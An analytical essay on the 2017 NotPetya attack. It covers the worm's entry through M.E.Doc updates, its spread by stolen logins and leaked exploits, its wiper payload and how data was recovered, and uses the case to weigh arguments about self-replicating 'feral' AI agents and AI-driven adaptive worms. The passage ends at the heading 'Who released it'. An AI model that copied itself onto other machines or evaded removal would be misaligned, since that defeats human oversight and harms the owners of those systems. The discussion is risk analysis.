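# NotPetya: a state attack with a clear aim and bounded damage

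## What NotPetya was and why it matters to arguments about AI risk

NotPetya was a self-spreading, data-destroying computer program that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, the eve of the country's Constitution Day. It entered through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program, and knocked out computers at banks, ministries, the railways, the postal service and Kyiv's Boryspil airport. It then spread abroad through the internal networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping group Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelez and FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express all lost systems, as did a hospital group in Pittsburgh and some companies in Russia itself. The Ukrainian government declared the attack over on 28 June, but TNT was still having trouble with deliveries in August. Halstead and Righetti,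 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that the attack cost about ten billion dollars, which plausibly makes it the most damaging cyberattack to date.

### Terms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help, so the people who release it only need to infect one or a few machines themselves. People also use the term more loosely. Many famous early worms spread by email and depended on somebody opening an attachment, and writers outside the security trade often call all such programs "viruses". NotPetya was a worm in the strict sense, because once inside a network it could spread without anyone clicking on anything.

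A worm usually gets into a machine through an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what its owner did not allow. A software maker that learns of the flaw can release a patch, an update that fixes it, but the patch protects only the people who install it. One of NotPetya's exploits, EternalBlue, attacked the file-sharing feature of Windows. The US National Security Agency developed it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released the patch.

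A malicious program's payload is the part that does the intended harm on arrival, and NotPetya's payload misled people at first. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data and demands payment for the key. NotPetya encrypted data and displayed a demand for 300 dollars in Bitcoin, much as an older piece of ransomware called Petya had done, but nobody who paid could get the data back. Researchers named it NotPetya because it resembled Petya but was a wiper, which is malicious software that destroys data.

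In a large organisation, Windows computers normally rely on a domain controller, a server that holds the network's accounts and controls who may log in and what they may use. An attacker who takes over a domain controller can command the machines that trust it, which makes lateral movement, the spread from one computer to others inside an organisation's network, much easier. If an organisation loses all its domain controllers, even its undamaged computers have no server to verify who their users are.

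### The argument in three steps

NotPetya contained no AI, but it matters to arguments about AI risk because some researchers worry about AI systems that could copy themselves onto other people's computers, keep running there and be hard to remove. Worms and viruses are the obvious precedent, and people draw opposite lessons from them.

1. Self-copying programs have circulated for decades without causing a catastrophe, so self-copying AI systems will probably not cause one either. This is a base-rate argument: it estimates a new danger from how often similar past cases ended in disaster.
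2. Past worms did limited harm because nothing and nobody was using them to do great harm. An AI system with aims would be a different matter, and the record of worms says little about it. Call this the no-aims explanation.
3. NotPetya had a state's aim behind it, and its damage was still bounded: large, but far short of a lasting or society-wide collapse. So the absence of aims cannot be what kept worms from causing a catastrophe.

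The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the base-rate argument clearly in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). He expects that some AI systems will sooner or later "go feral", meaning that they will reproduce without human supervision, either by accident or because somebody malicious releases them. He also accepts that they would be very hard to eradicate, since any imperfect attempt would spare the copies best at evading it, much as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. But he denies that this would mean the end of the world. He calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs". A new virus has an advantage until defenders learn to recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to delay this. Defenders still catch up long before every computer is infected. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and Boudry expects it to continue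 in the same way, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He allows one exception, a rogue system that improves itself so fast that nobody has time to respond, but he finds it implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

That essay gives two reasons for calm: the record of past attacks, and a mechanism (defenders who catch up) that would explain it. The argument depends on the mechanism more than it might seem, because the record is short. Halstead and Righetti use a list of major attacks compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. It contains seventeen worms from 1999 to 2017, of which only four destroyed, corrupted or encrypted data: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. Suppose that every major worm had the same independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The probability of seeing no catastrophe in seventeen attempts is then (1 − *p*)^17, which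 stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 16 per cent. Seventeen worms without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk of nearly one in six per worm. Anyone who thinks the risk is far lower needs a reason besides the count, such as Boudry's argument that defenders catch up.

A base rate also depends on which past cases the new one is compared with. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimates the rate for disasters in general. He finds eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. All eleven were epidemics, wars or famines. Many new technologies have appeared without causing anything on that scale, so Steinhardt does not raise his estimate above the base rate just because something is a new technology. He might raise it if the technology shares a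 property with past causes of catastrophe, such as self-replication, as in germs and invasive species, or the coordinated pursuit of land, resources or power, as in armies. He thinks AI has something of both. A self-copying AI system therefore looks like a nuisance if it is compared with computer worms, but more dangerous if it is compared with plagues and armies.

Like Boudry, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why autonomous replicating agents are probably not an …*, favors the defenders, though its case is about AI agents weaker than the best available. The most capable AI needs expensive chips, whose owners have every reason to notice a theft and reset the machines. Weaker systems can run on ordinary computers, but the post predicts that stronger AI will already have found and closed the security holes they would need. One commenter replied that a worm only has to be good at infecting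 machines and spreading, not match the best AI systems at everything, and that it runs on stolen computing power while defenders pay for theirs.

The no-aims explanation is a natural reply to all this and doesn't come from any particular author. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about AI agents that could spread by copying the small text files that define them, comes close to it. The essay says that computer viruses "replicate easily but lack agency and adaptability", but it does not give this as the reason they did so little harm. It also likens the agents to viruses in having "a range of goals", including mischief and financial gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that viruses have no goals.

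In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio judged that rogue AI systems would most likely be goal-driven, meaning that they act to achieve the goals they are given. If so, the limited harm done by past viruses and worms, which had no goals, is weak evidence that AI is safe. But their low intelligence could also explain the limited harm. The forum post *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat* notes that viruses have historically been "annoyances" and asks how much smarter one would have to be to become a grave threat, for instance if it could read the programs on a computer and work out how to exploit them. On that view, worse intentions on the part of the makers would not have changed much.

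### The operator's aim and the program's aim

Much of the dispute depends on which of two meanings "aim" has. It can mean the operator's aim, which is the goal of the people who release a program, or the program's aim, which is a goal the program pursues by adjusting what it does as it runs. Like a landmine, a program can serve its operator's aim without having an aim of its own.

If the no-aims explanation means that nobody behind the worms wanted anything, it is false even without NotPetya as a counterexample. Halstead and Righetti tried to establish the motives behind the seventeen worms. Four were clearly attempts to make money, including WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released to raise funds a month before NotPetya. About a quarter may have been attempts at broad destruction. A few makers seem to have wanted to prove their skill, and the motive is unknown for roughly 30 per cent.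 The list does support a weaker claim, that few of these people were trying to do very great harm and had the means to do it. An operator's aims can also limit the damage. For example, the criminals behind Conficker, which infected around ten million systems from 2008 onwards, assembled an enormous network of captured machines but never used it for a significant attack because they feared prosecution.

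The rejoinder has force because NotPetya's operator was a state that meant to destroy things, but the program itself had no aim in the sense just given. Its makers decided in advance how it would spread and what it would do on arrival, and each copy carried out those instructions. It could try more than one prepared way into a machine, but if they all failed, it could not devise another. Some viruses can rewrite their own code, but this doesn't amount to an aim if the rewriting only disguises the program and doesn't find a way around an obstacle.

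*Personality Self-Replicators* describes its agents as problem solvers that try to find a way past whatever obstacle they meet. It says that they want things "in the behaviorist sense", and the program has an aim in the same sense. Saying so is a claim only about what the program does when something blocks it, and leaves open whether the program has a mind.

An operator's aim and a program's aim can occur together. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm that researchers at the University of Toronto built around a language model and released in a test network. The imagined attacker sets the objective, which is to infect as many machines as possible, and then withdraws; the worm chooses its approach to each machine and may write new code for the purpose. In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*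 (2026), the contrast is with traditional worms, which exploit one flaw and stop when people patch it. (That is too simple for NotPetya, which also used stolen passwords, but NotPetya's methods were still a fixed set.)

A program could also have an aim that no operator gave it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates the threat of AI worms that people deploy on purpose from that of AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Boudry draws a similar distinction. He writes that when bad actors breed AI systems for attack, the harm still derives from human intentions, and he reserves the word "feral" for systems whose reproduction no human controls. Halstead and Righetti limit their estimates to worms that, like NotPetya, cannot act as agents and change their own code after release.

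### What each side would expect of an attack like NotPetya

Somebody in early 2017 could have asked forecasters what would happen if a military intelligence service released a wiper that spread by itself and contained an NSA exploit.

Someone who reasons as Boudry does would have predicted a few very bad days and then containment. The attacker's malice would not have changed the forecast much, since defenders have coped with plenty of other malware that had malicious people behind it. But the forecast depends on defenders containing such attacks. If they do, there should be evidence that they closed the holes and cut off infected machines in time to limit NotPetya's damage. If something else limited the damage, the prediction would be correct, but the case would not support the reasoning behind it.

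If the no-aims explanation refers to the operator's aims, it predicts that NotPetya would do much more harm than a worm somebody released out of curiosity, and that most of the harm would fall where the operator wanted it. It does not predict global collapse, because states rarely want one and because a worm is hard to control and may damage the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it reached Russian companies. Evidence that the GRU wanted far more destruction than it got, and that something outside its control prevented it, would count against this version of the explanation.

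If the explanation concerns the program's own aim, NotPetya belongs with the earlier worms, however hostile the people who released it were. We would then expect it to do great damage where its prepared methods worked and to stop where they didn't, so the bounded damage is no surprise. It leaves open what would happen with a program that could look for another way in.

All of these forecasts allow for damage of about ten billion dollars, so we can't use the total to choose between them. We could instead look at what the GRU built the program to destroy and to spare, which machines it failed to enter, and whether anyone's defences stopped it or it ran out of computers it could reach.

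## How NotPetya entered networks and spread

NotPetya's operators delivered it to organisations in Ukraine through M.E.Doc, and the program then copied itself to other machines it could find on the same internal network. The operators could choose when to deliver it and to whom, but they had far less control over where the copies went.

### The compromised update server

About 80 per cent of businesses in Ukraine used M.E.Doc in 2017, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco. Many foreign companies with offices there used it too. Anyone who could tamper with M.E.Doc's updates had a way into most Ukrainian businesses without breaking into each one.

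The attackers had stolen an M.E.Doc administrator's login. On the company's website, Cisco Talos found a web shell dated 31 May 2017, a hidden page that lets an outsider run commands on the server. The attackers had probably got in earlier. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the antivirus company ESET, lists three M.E.Doc updates that contained a backdoor, a concealed means of access. They came out on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers had built the backdoor into one of M.E.Doc's own components, which ESET thinks they could hardly have done without the program's source code.

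Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official identification number, which M.E.Doc stores with the organisation's accounts. The backdoor collected these numbers, including several from one computer if an accountant there looked after several organisations. The attackers could therefore identify each organisation they had reached and decide what to do with it. The backdoor also collected usernames and passwords for email and for proxy servers, the machines through which many offices connect to the internet.

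M.E.Doc regularly checks its maker's server for a new version, and the attackers hid the backdoor's traffic by attaching the stolen information to the same kind of request. A company that monitored its connections would have seen its accounting software contacting the software's maker. The server's replies could carry any of six commands, which let the attackers, for example, copy files from the computer or run their own programs on it. ESET considers the backdoor a complete tool for espionage and sabotage.

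The backdoor was unreliable, though, because M.E.Doc's developers kept releasing updates without it. They released a clean update on 17 May, two days after the second compromised version. On 18 May the attackers sent out a different piece of ransomware, which infected few machines. ESET suggests that the attackers did not expect the clean update and that most customers had already installed it, which removed the backdoor. In June the attackers launched NotPetya five days after the compromised update.

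### The launch on 27 June

That morning somebody logged in to M.E.Doc's update server with the stolen login, took full control of it and changed its settings to forward requests from customers' computers to a second server that the attackers controlled. The first error message from this diversion dates from 09:12 UTC and the last from 12:31. Cisco Talos saw no new organisation become infected outside that period. Microsoft, which could observe some of its customers' machines, saw M.E.Doc's updater start NotPetya at about 10:30. At 12:33 the attackers restored the original settings, and somebody erased the second server that evening.

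The two technical investigations of M.E.Doc suggest that the update of 22 June contained only the backdoor, and that the operators sent NotPetya through it on the 27th. One of the backdoor's six commands exactly matches the way NotPetya started on the first machines. The infections also began and ended with the diversion on the update server, which would be a strange coincidence if NotPetya had already been on every customer's computer. If so, the operators could have called off the attack as late as the morning of the 27th, or sent the program to only some customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack on Maersk for the US Department of Energy, instead states that the update contained NotPetya, which then lay dormant for five days.

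Some early reports blamed infected emails, and a press story that Symmetrical Data Security (2017) reposted mentioned a hacked Ukrainian regional website that offered visitors a fake Windows update. But Cisco Talos concluded that every installation came through M.E.Doc. It traced the email theory to Lokibot, an unrelated piece of malware that was also on some of the earliest infected machines.

### The search for other machines

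In each organisation, the first infected machine ran M.E.Doc. NotPetya then searched the network for others. Computers on an office network have numerical addresses, which administrators group into ranges. On an ordinary workstation, NotPetya tried the addresses in the machine's own range, typically 256, to find computers that responded on the channels Windows uses for file sharing. Igal Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, analysed NotPetya's network traffic and found that it also requested the list of workstations and domain controllers that Windows keeps.

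NotPetya could find more computers to infect when it ran on a server, especially a domain controller. Many networks use a service called DHCP, which assigns an address to each computer that joins and so keeps a record of the address ranges in use and the computers in them. NotPetya looked up this record and tried to spread to the computers listed. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) identifies this as an innovation in otherwise normal worm behaviour. A copy with the record did not need to guess addresses and could spread directly to distant parts of a company's network.

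NotPetya did all of this inside networks it had already entered. *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, pointed out soon after the outbreak that it did not search the wider internet for victims. WannaCry had done so the month before, spreading to as many as 10,000 computers an hour at its peak, according to Columbia University's public affairs school (Columbia SIPA, 2022). A Kryptos Logic researcher suggested that NotPetya might escape onto the internet by accident. It calculated the local address range from the computer's own settings, so on a machine with a public address and a badly wrong setting, that range could include thousands of strangers' computers. The researcher did not test this, for safety reasons.

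By the time of the NotPetya attack, Kryptos Logic had recorded more than ten million blocked WannaCry infection attempts, which it took as a sign that many computers still lacked the patch against EternalBlue. But NotPetya could find such computers only if they shared a network with a machine it had already infected. A company was therefore out of reach, even with badly maintained computers, if it neither used M.E.Doc nor had a connection to an infected network. Good maintenance did not remove the risk for companies that had such a connection.

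### Stolen passwords and ordinary tools

Windows keeps users' login details in memory while they are logged on, so that they don't have to type a password each time they open a shared folder. NotPetya carried a tool that read these details out of memory. Microsoft found that the tool shared code with Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting passwords. The tool only worked if NotPetya had high privileges on the machine. Without them, NotPetya could still act as the user whose account it was running under. It also collected some passwords that people had saved on the computer.

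NotPetya then used the stolen login to connect to the other machine and copied itself into a shared folder that Windows reserves for administrators, as an administrator would to install software remotely. It started the copy with PsExec, a legitimate program for running software on remote machines, or with WMIC, a Windows tool that can do the same job. NotPetya carried PsExec with it under a different file name.

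A company can't easily prevent this by switching the tools off, because its technicians need at least one way to manage computers remotely, and an intruder with a valid login can use it too. Microsoft therefore advised customers to concentrate on protecting logins.

Sources disagree on how many logins NotPetya could use at once. According to Microsoft's 2018 review, it could impersonate any account with an active session on the infected machine. In his laboratory tests, Gofman found that it used only the current account and one other, the last in memory. Even a single login could give NotPetya access to nearly every computer it could contact if it belonged to a domain administrator, who has authority over all the Windows machines in the organisation.

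### The two leaked exploits

When stolen logins failed, NotPetya could use EternalBlue or EternalRomance, a second exploit from the Shadow Brokers leak that attacks the same Windows feature. The NSA had kept EternalBlue to itself for five years, so defenders started late. Columbia SIPA notes that Microsoft had reportedly received a warning before the leak, which would explain how it could release a patch on 14 March 2017. That was fifteen weeks before NotPetya, but only newer versions of Windows got the patch in March. Some older versions got one only after the leak, and the oldest never did.

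Accounts of how much the exploits contributed changed over time. Kryptos Logic put EternalBlue first in its early description. In a later analysis, Gofman found that NotPetya tried an exploit on a machine only after its other methods had failed there. Microsoft reviewed the attacks it had investigated and concluded that most of the spread had come from stolen logins, probably because WannaCry had frightened organisations into installing the March patch. Microsoft's evidence is the best of the three, although the companies in its review may have patched sooner than a small business in Ukraine.

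NotPetya also skipped the exploits if it found certain antivirus programs running on the infected machine. Its makers had chosen this in advance, as they had the order in which it tried its methods.

### Why patched machines were not safe

The March patch fixed the flaw that let an outsider run code on a computer without logging in. NotPetya could still spread to fully patched machines by using an administrator's login, because the account was allowed to copy files to them and start programs.

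Microsoft describes an organisation that had installed the patch on 97 per cent of its computers and still lost machines throughout its network. A firm with 1,000 computers, for example, might have 30 without the patch. If NotPetya arrives on an accountant's computer and finds no useful login there, it can still use an exploit to enter the 30 unpatched machines and search their memory for one. If a domain administrator is logged on to any of them, NotPetya takes that login and uses it to enter the other 970.

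Suppose there is such a login on 5 per cent of the firm's computers at any moment, scattered at random. The chance that at least one of the 30 unpatched machines has such a login is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent. If the firm had left only five machines unpatched, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. Patching the last few machines is therefore well worth doing, but even a firm that patches all of them isn't safe. M.E.Doc's updater delivered NotPetya without any exploit, and if an administrator was logged on to the computer that ran M.E.Doc, NotPetya could spread from there without any unpatched machines.

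Colin Scott, an IT worker in Scotland, described almost this situation in a post quoted by KCUR (2017), a public radio station in Kansas City. "We were pretty patched up," he wrote, but the patches evidently hadn't reached every machine. One infected computer was enough if the program could get a domain administrator's login from it.

### Two firms with the same number of machines

How far a single infection could spread also depended on how a company had laid out its network. Suppose two firms have 1,000 computers each, and in both NotPetya has obtained an administrator's login that works on every machine.

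The first firm has an open network, in which any computer can connect to any other, so one infection can lead to the loss of all 1,000. The second firm has divided its network into ten parts of 100 computers and blocks file sharing and remote administration between them. One infection there can reach at most 99 other machines. The stolen login is valid on the remaining 900, but NotPetya cannot connect to them to use it.

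The advantage shrinks if the program gets in at several places. If each initial infection is equally likely to occur in any of the ten parts, *k* of them put an average of 1,000 × (1 − 0.9^*k*) machines within reach.

| Separate first infections | Machines within reach, open network | Machines within reach, ten closed parts (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 271 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 651 |

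A company usually needs its accounting software on only a few computers, and these are likely to be in the same part of the network, so the first row is probably closest to what happened with M.E.Doc.

Keeping the ten parts closed is hard because employees in all of them need to log in, and it is convenient to let them use the same domain controllers. If NotPetya can infect a domain controller that is allowed to connect to every part, it can again reach all 1,000 computers, and the DHCP record may supply their addresses. Such a server also speeds up the spread in the open firm. A thousand computers need at least four ranges of 256 addresses, so a workstation that tried only the addresses in its own range would find about a quarter of the firm at first.

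### Across borders

A multinational's office in Ukraine was often connected to the rest of the company's network, so tax software that the firm needed in one country could expose its computers in all the others. This is how NotPetya, which entered through Ukrainian accounting software and did not search the internet for targets, infected machines in the United States and Brazil.

Maersk is the best-documented case. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the company had installed the compromised M.E.Doc update on a server in its Ukrainian office. An administrator accessed that server on 26 June, which allowed NotPetya to steal the administrator's login the next day and use it to spread through Maersk's network worldwide.

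In June 2017, Microsoft disconnected the whole of Ukraine from its network after learning that NotPetya had infected a supplier's device. Its head of security, Bret Arsenault, later recalled that the company "had seconds to make the decision" (ITPro, *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*). Microsoft's network was open, and the company closed off the Ukrainian part by hand while the attack was under way. Cisco Talos advised any organisation with ties to Ukraine to put its systems there on a separate network in advance, allow only the access it absolutely needed, and install intrusion detection equipment on the links to its Ukrainian branches.

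### Speed

Few companies had time to do what Microsoft did. Idaho National Laboratory reports that NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide within about an hour. Microsoft's *Overview of rapid cyberattacks* (2018), which draws on the company's work with large customers, found that NotPetya and WannaCry took down most or all of a customer's systems in roughly one hour.

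NotPetya spread quickly partly because each copy attacked many machines at the same time, and each machine it infected began to do the same. If the number of infected computers at Maersk had doubled steadily from one to 49,000 in seven minutes, each doubling would have taken about 27 seconds. The real spread was probably less regular, since a copy on a well-connected server could infect a great many machines at once.

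Victims also had little warning. The damage became visible only after a machine restarted, and Microsoft found that each copy of NotPetya scheduled the restart for a random time between ten minutes and an hour ahead. If Maersk's seven minutes are correct, NotPetya had finished spreading through the company before the first computer restarted, so disconnecting a computer once it showed a strange screen would have protected very little.

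### How many machines, and where

Estimates of the number of infected machines differ by a factor of more than thirty. On the day of the attack, Microsoft reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had "encountered" NotPetya and that it had seen infections in 64 other countries. It later put the worldwide total at fewer than 20,000, lower than it had expected, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Halstead and Righetti estimate about 670,000.

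Microsoft's figures come from telemetry, the reports that its software automatically sends from customers' computers. They would leave out computers that ran only another company's antivirus program or stopped working before they could send a report. They may also include some computers that were unharmed because their defences blocked the malware.

Maersk's losses alone show that Microsoft's telemetry missed many infected machines. More than 70 per cent of the machines in Microsoft's count were in Ukraine, which leaves fewer than 6,000 for the rest of the world. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk, a Danish company with offices worldwide, had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers. Some of those may have been in Ukraine or never infected, but the total is still several times Microsoft's figure for all countries outside Ukraine.

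The figure of 670,000 is also an estimate. Halstead and Righetti took an estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine from a 2021 article by Maschmeyer and divided it by 0.75, because ESET had put Ukraine's share of all infections at 75 per cent. This gives about 667,000. If Ukraine's share had been 60 per cent, the result would be 833,000, and with 90 per cent it would be 556,000. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the 500,000 is right.

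Only rough evidence is available to check that number against. Dmytro Shymkiv, who had run Microsoft's Ukrainian business before he became deputy head of the presidential administration, thought that NotPetya had compromised 10 per cent of the PCs in Ukrainian government and business and wrecked half of those. He called this a "guesstimate", according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. His estimate would agree with the 500,000 if Ukraine had about five million such PCs. The Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies. Across 2,000 companies, Microsoft's 12,500 machines would average about six each, which seems too few for a program that often took over whole networks. The 500,000 would average 250 each, which seems high for an ordinary business, though a few banks and ministries could raise the average a lot, and the police may not have known of every victim.

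The true total was therefore probably well above 50,000 and may have been in the hundreds of thousands, but we shouldn't treat 670,000 as a measurement. The choice of figure also changes how NotPetya compares with WannaCry, for which Halstead and Righetti give about 230,000 infections. NotPetya infected almost three times as many machines by their numbers, but fewer than a tenth as many if we use Microsoft's count for NotPetya.

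The sources agree more closely on where the machines were. In ESET's early figures, which Symmetrical Data Security reproduced, Germany had 9 per cent of the detections, Poland 6 per cent and Serbia 3 per cent, while some 60 other countries had less than 1 per cent each. Ukraine therefore had roughly 80 per cent at most, which is consistent with Halstead and Righetti's figure of 75 per cent and Microsoft's "more than 70".

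This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ESET and Microsoft each counted detections on machines that ran their own software. The percentages for Poland and Serbia may partly reflect where ESET had customers. Counting the machines that both companies missed could also raise or lower Ukraine's share. Maersk's losses would lower it, but if there really were 500,000 infections in Ukraine, Microsoft missed nearly all of those too, and including them would raise it. Even so, most of the infected machines were very likely in Ukraine, because nearly all of M.E.Doc's users were there and NotPetya could only leave the country through a network that crossed the border.

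## What it destroyed and what its makers wanted

While Windows was running on an infected computer, NotPetya encrypted documents and replaced the code that starts the machine. When the computer restarted, the replacement code encrypted the disk's index of files. The victim saw a demand for money only after that.

### From infection to ransom note

According to *NotPetya Technical Analysis*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, NotPetya generated a random key on each machine and used it to encrypt files of 65 types, including office documents, mail archives, databases, backups and the disks of virtual machines. The list contains no common format for photographs, music or video. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (Conti, Gangwal and Ruj, 2018) reports that ransomware usually targets pictures and videos too, so the makers seem to have been targeting offices rather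 than households. According to CrowdStrike's *NotPetya Technical Analysis Part II*, if a file was larger than one megabyte, NotPetya encrypted only the first megabyte. That takes less time and still stops most programs from opening the file.

A PC starts by reading the first sector of its disk, 512 bytes that tell it how to load the operating system. NotPetya replaced this sector with its own loader and wrote a small program into the sectors after it. It also stored a second random key there, along with the Bitcoin address for the ransom and an ID code for the victim. None of this was visible while Windows was running, and NotPetya meanwhile spread to other machines.

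After the restart, the computer appeared to be checking its disk for errors. At Maersk's headquarters in Copenhagen, some screens showed the words "repairing file system on C:" and a warning not to turn the computer off, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The warning discouraged people from interrupting the small program, which was really encrypting the Master File Table, the index that records the name, size and position of every file on the disk. The program also erased the key, then restarted the computer again and displayed the ransom demand.

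The first restart also stopped the machine from infecting others. The small program ran without Windows and had no way to use the network. CrowdStrike lists the only basic functions it used: reading and writing the disk, displaying text, reading the keyboard and restarting. The restart came after a delay of at most an hour, so an infected machine normally had no longer than that to infect others, whereas a worm that left its machines running could have used them for days.

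### Why paying was useless

NotPetya's makers reused disk-encrypting code from the original Petya, whose operators could undo the damage. Petya encrypted the disk's key with the operators' public key and displayed the result as the victim's identification code. A victim who paid sent this code to the operators, who recovered the disk's key with their private key, the only key that could decrypt the code.

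NotPetya displayed a similar code, but Malwarebytes' *EternalPetya and the lost Salsa20 key* (2017) found that the code was a random string. NotPetya generated this string before the disk's key, so it contained no information about the key. *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*, published on Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, reached the same conclusion from its own test.

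A reader of Securelist objected that the operators could have kept a table matching each random code to a key. But each infected machine generated its own key, so NotPetya would have had to send the key to the operators before erasing it. CrowdStrike's account of the program mentions no such transmission. The email address in the ransom demand soon stopped working anyway, so victims could not contact the operators.

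NotPetya did keep a way to recover the documents it had encrypted under Windows. It encrypted the documents' key with a public key and saved the result in README.txt, so whoever held the matching private key could decrypt the documents. But on a computer with an encrypted index, the victim could not open README.txt, and the code on the screen was useless.

NotPetya was a wiper in effect, and its makers probably intended that. They did make some mistakes, such as a wrong setting that Suiche mentions in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, in the routine that encrypted documents. But they protected the documents' key correctly, so they knew how to protect the disk's key as the original Petya had. Instead they wrote a routine that produced a convincing fake of the protected key. It is hard to see how anyone could do that by mistake, and Malwarebytes also concluded that the makers never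 meant anyone to restore the disk's key.

Suiche, a security researcher, gave another argument that the destruction was intended. NotPetya overwrote 18 sectors near the start of the disk without keeping a copy, whereas the original Petya had saved what it replaced. Others pointed out that these sectors are unused on most machines. Suiche accepted that they matter only in some cases and called the overwriting sloppy. The overwriting is therefore weaker evidence of intent than the fake code.

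### What the ransom address received

By 7 December 2017, the ransom address had received 70 payments worth 10,284 dollars at the exchange rates on the days they arrived. Conti and colleagues classify 33 of them, worth 9,836 dollars, as ransoms because they roughly match the 300 dollars NotPetya demanded. The other 37 averaged about 12 dollars each. On the day of the attack, the address received 27 payments worth roughly 8,000 dollars. Victims probably stopped paying once they heard that nobody was getting data back.

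If the attack cost ten billion dollars, its operators received about one dollar for every million dollars of damage. The low takings do not prove that they had no interest in money, because WannaCry's operators apparently did want money and had received only about 99,500 dollars by the same date. Suiche, however, argued that WannaCry had already shown that widely spreading ransomware makes little money, so a state could use the ransomware disguise without expecting to profit.

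IBTimes UK's *Are NotPetya hackers back?* reported that somebody withdrew nearly all of the ransom money, 3.97 bitcoin, on 4 July. Messages then appeared on two text-sharing sites offering the private key for 100 bitcoin, about 250,000 dollars. SecurityWeek noted that shortly before, two small payments had gone from the ransom funds to accounts associated with those sites. The offer was to decrypt any hard disk "except boot disks", the disks from which computers start and on which NotPetya replaced the start-up code and encrypted the index.

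The technology site Motherboard tested the claim by sending the people behind the offer an encrypted Word document. They returned it correctly decrypted about two hours later but did not respond when asked to decrypt another file. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov also concluded that whoever wrote the messages had the private key. WIRED's statement that no key existed is therefore right about the encrypted disks but wrong about the documents. Suiche suspected that the offer was meant to confuse researchers and journalists. A criminal who wanted to sell the key would have had good reason to decrypt the second file.

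### What victims could recover

How much a victim could recover depended on how much control NotPetya had gained over the machine. Without administrator rights, it could encrypt only the user's documents, and Windows kept working. Dmitry Sklyarov, an expert at the security company Positive Technologies, told IBTimes India that recovering those documents required the private key. Even the key might not have recovered larger files. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says in BetaNews' *Petya attackers make $250,000 demand* that an encryption error had made them impossible to decrypt. The creator of the original Petya published his own private key after the attack, but Malwarebytes' *The key to old Petya versions has been published* explains that it could help only victims of earlier versions. NotPetya had never used that key to protect a disk's encryption key.

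On computers running Kaspersky's antivirus program, NotPetya overwrote the first ten sectors of the disk with meaningless data instead of encrypting the index. This prevented the computer from starting. CrowdStrike found that the owner could repair this with an ordinary Windows installation disk, but the encrypted documents remained encrypted.

Where NotPetya had encrypted the index, its makers had thrown away the key, but a mistake they copied from the original Petya made it possible to recover most of the data without one. Petya and NotPetya used a cipher called Salsa20. It turns a key into a long sequence of random-looking bytes, the keystream, and combines each byte of the data with one byte of the keystream by an operation called XOR:

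encrypted data = original data XOR keystream

XOR reverses itself, so anyone who knows a piece of the original data can combine it with the encrypted version to get that piece of the keystream:

keystream = encrypted data XOR original data

This is harmless if every part of the disk uses a new stretch of keystream. Each record in the index is 1,024 bytes long, so NotPetya should have moved 1,024 bytes along the keystream for each one. But the programmer gave the cipher the sector number instead of the position in bytes. A record takes up two sectors, so NotPetya moved only two bytes along and reused nearly all of the same keystream.

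CrowdStrike's *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya* describes a test on an index of 27,984 records, about 28.7 million bytes. Because of the mistake, NotPetya encrypted the index with only about 57,000 bytes of keystream, using each byte about 500 times on average. Nearly every record begins with the same eight bytes, so the researchers could calculate the keystream at those positions and use it to decrypt other records. This restored 98.1 per cent of the index. They then refined the method by estimating the contents of other positions from 1.1 million records on ordinary Windows computers, and restored 99.97 per cent.

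Restoring the index does not restore all the files, but researchers found ways to recover many of them too. Positive Technologies published a method for recovering the whole disk and tested it on a disk from a victim company. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya*, which calls the work "tedious, yet possible", reports that the company's researchers recovered almost all files on a test disk. On victims' disks, they could reconstruct 74 to 98 per cent of the keystream in all cases but one.

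It is less clear how often such a disk also held documents that only the private key could decrypt. CrowdStrike says in its technical analysis that NotPetya encrypted documents as well as the index. According to Sklyarov, it encrypted documents separately only when it lacked administrator rights. CrowdStrike's success with real disks suggests he was right about at least some machines, since breaking Salsa20 would not have decrypted the separately encrypted documents.

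### Who released it

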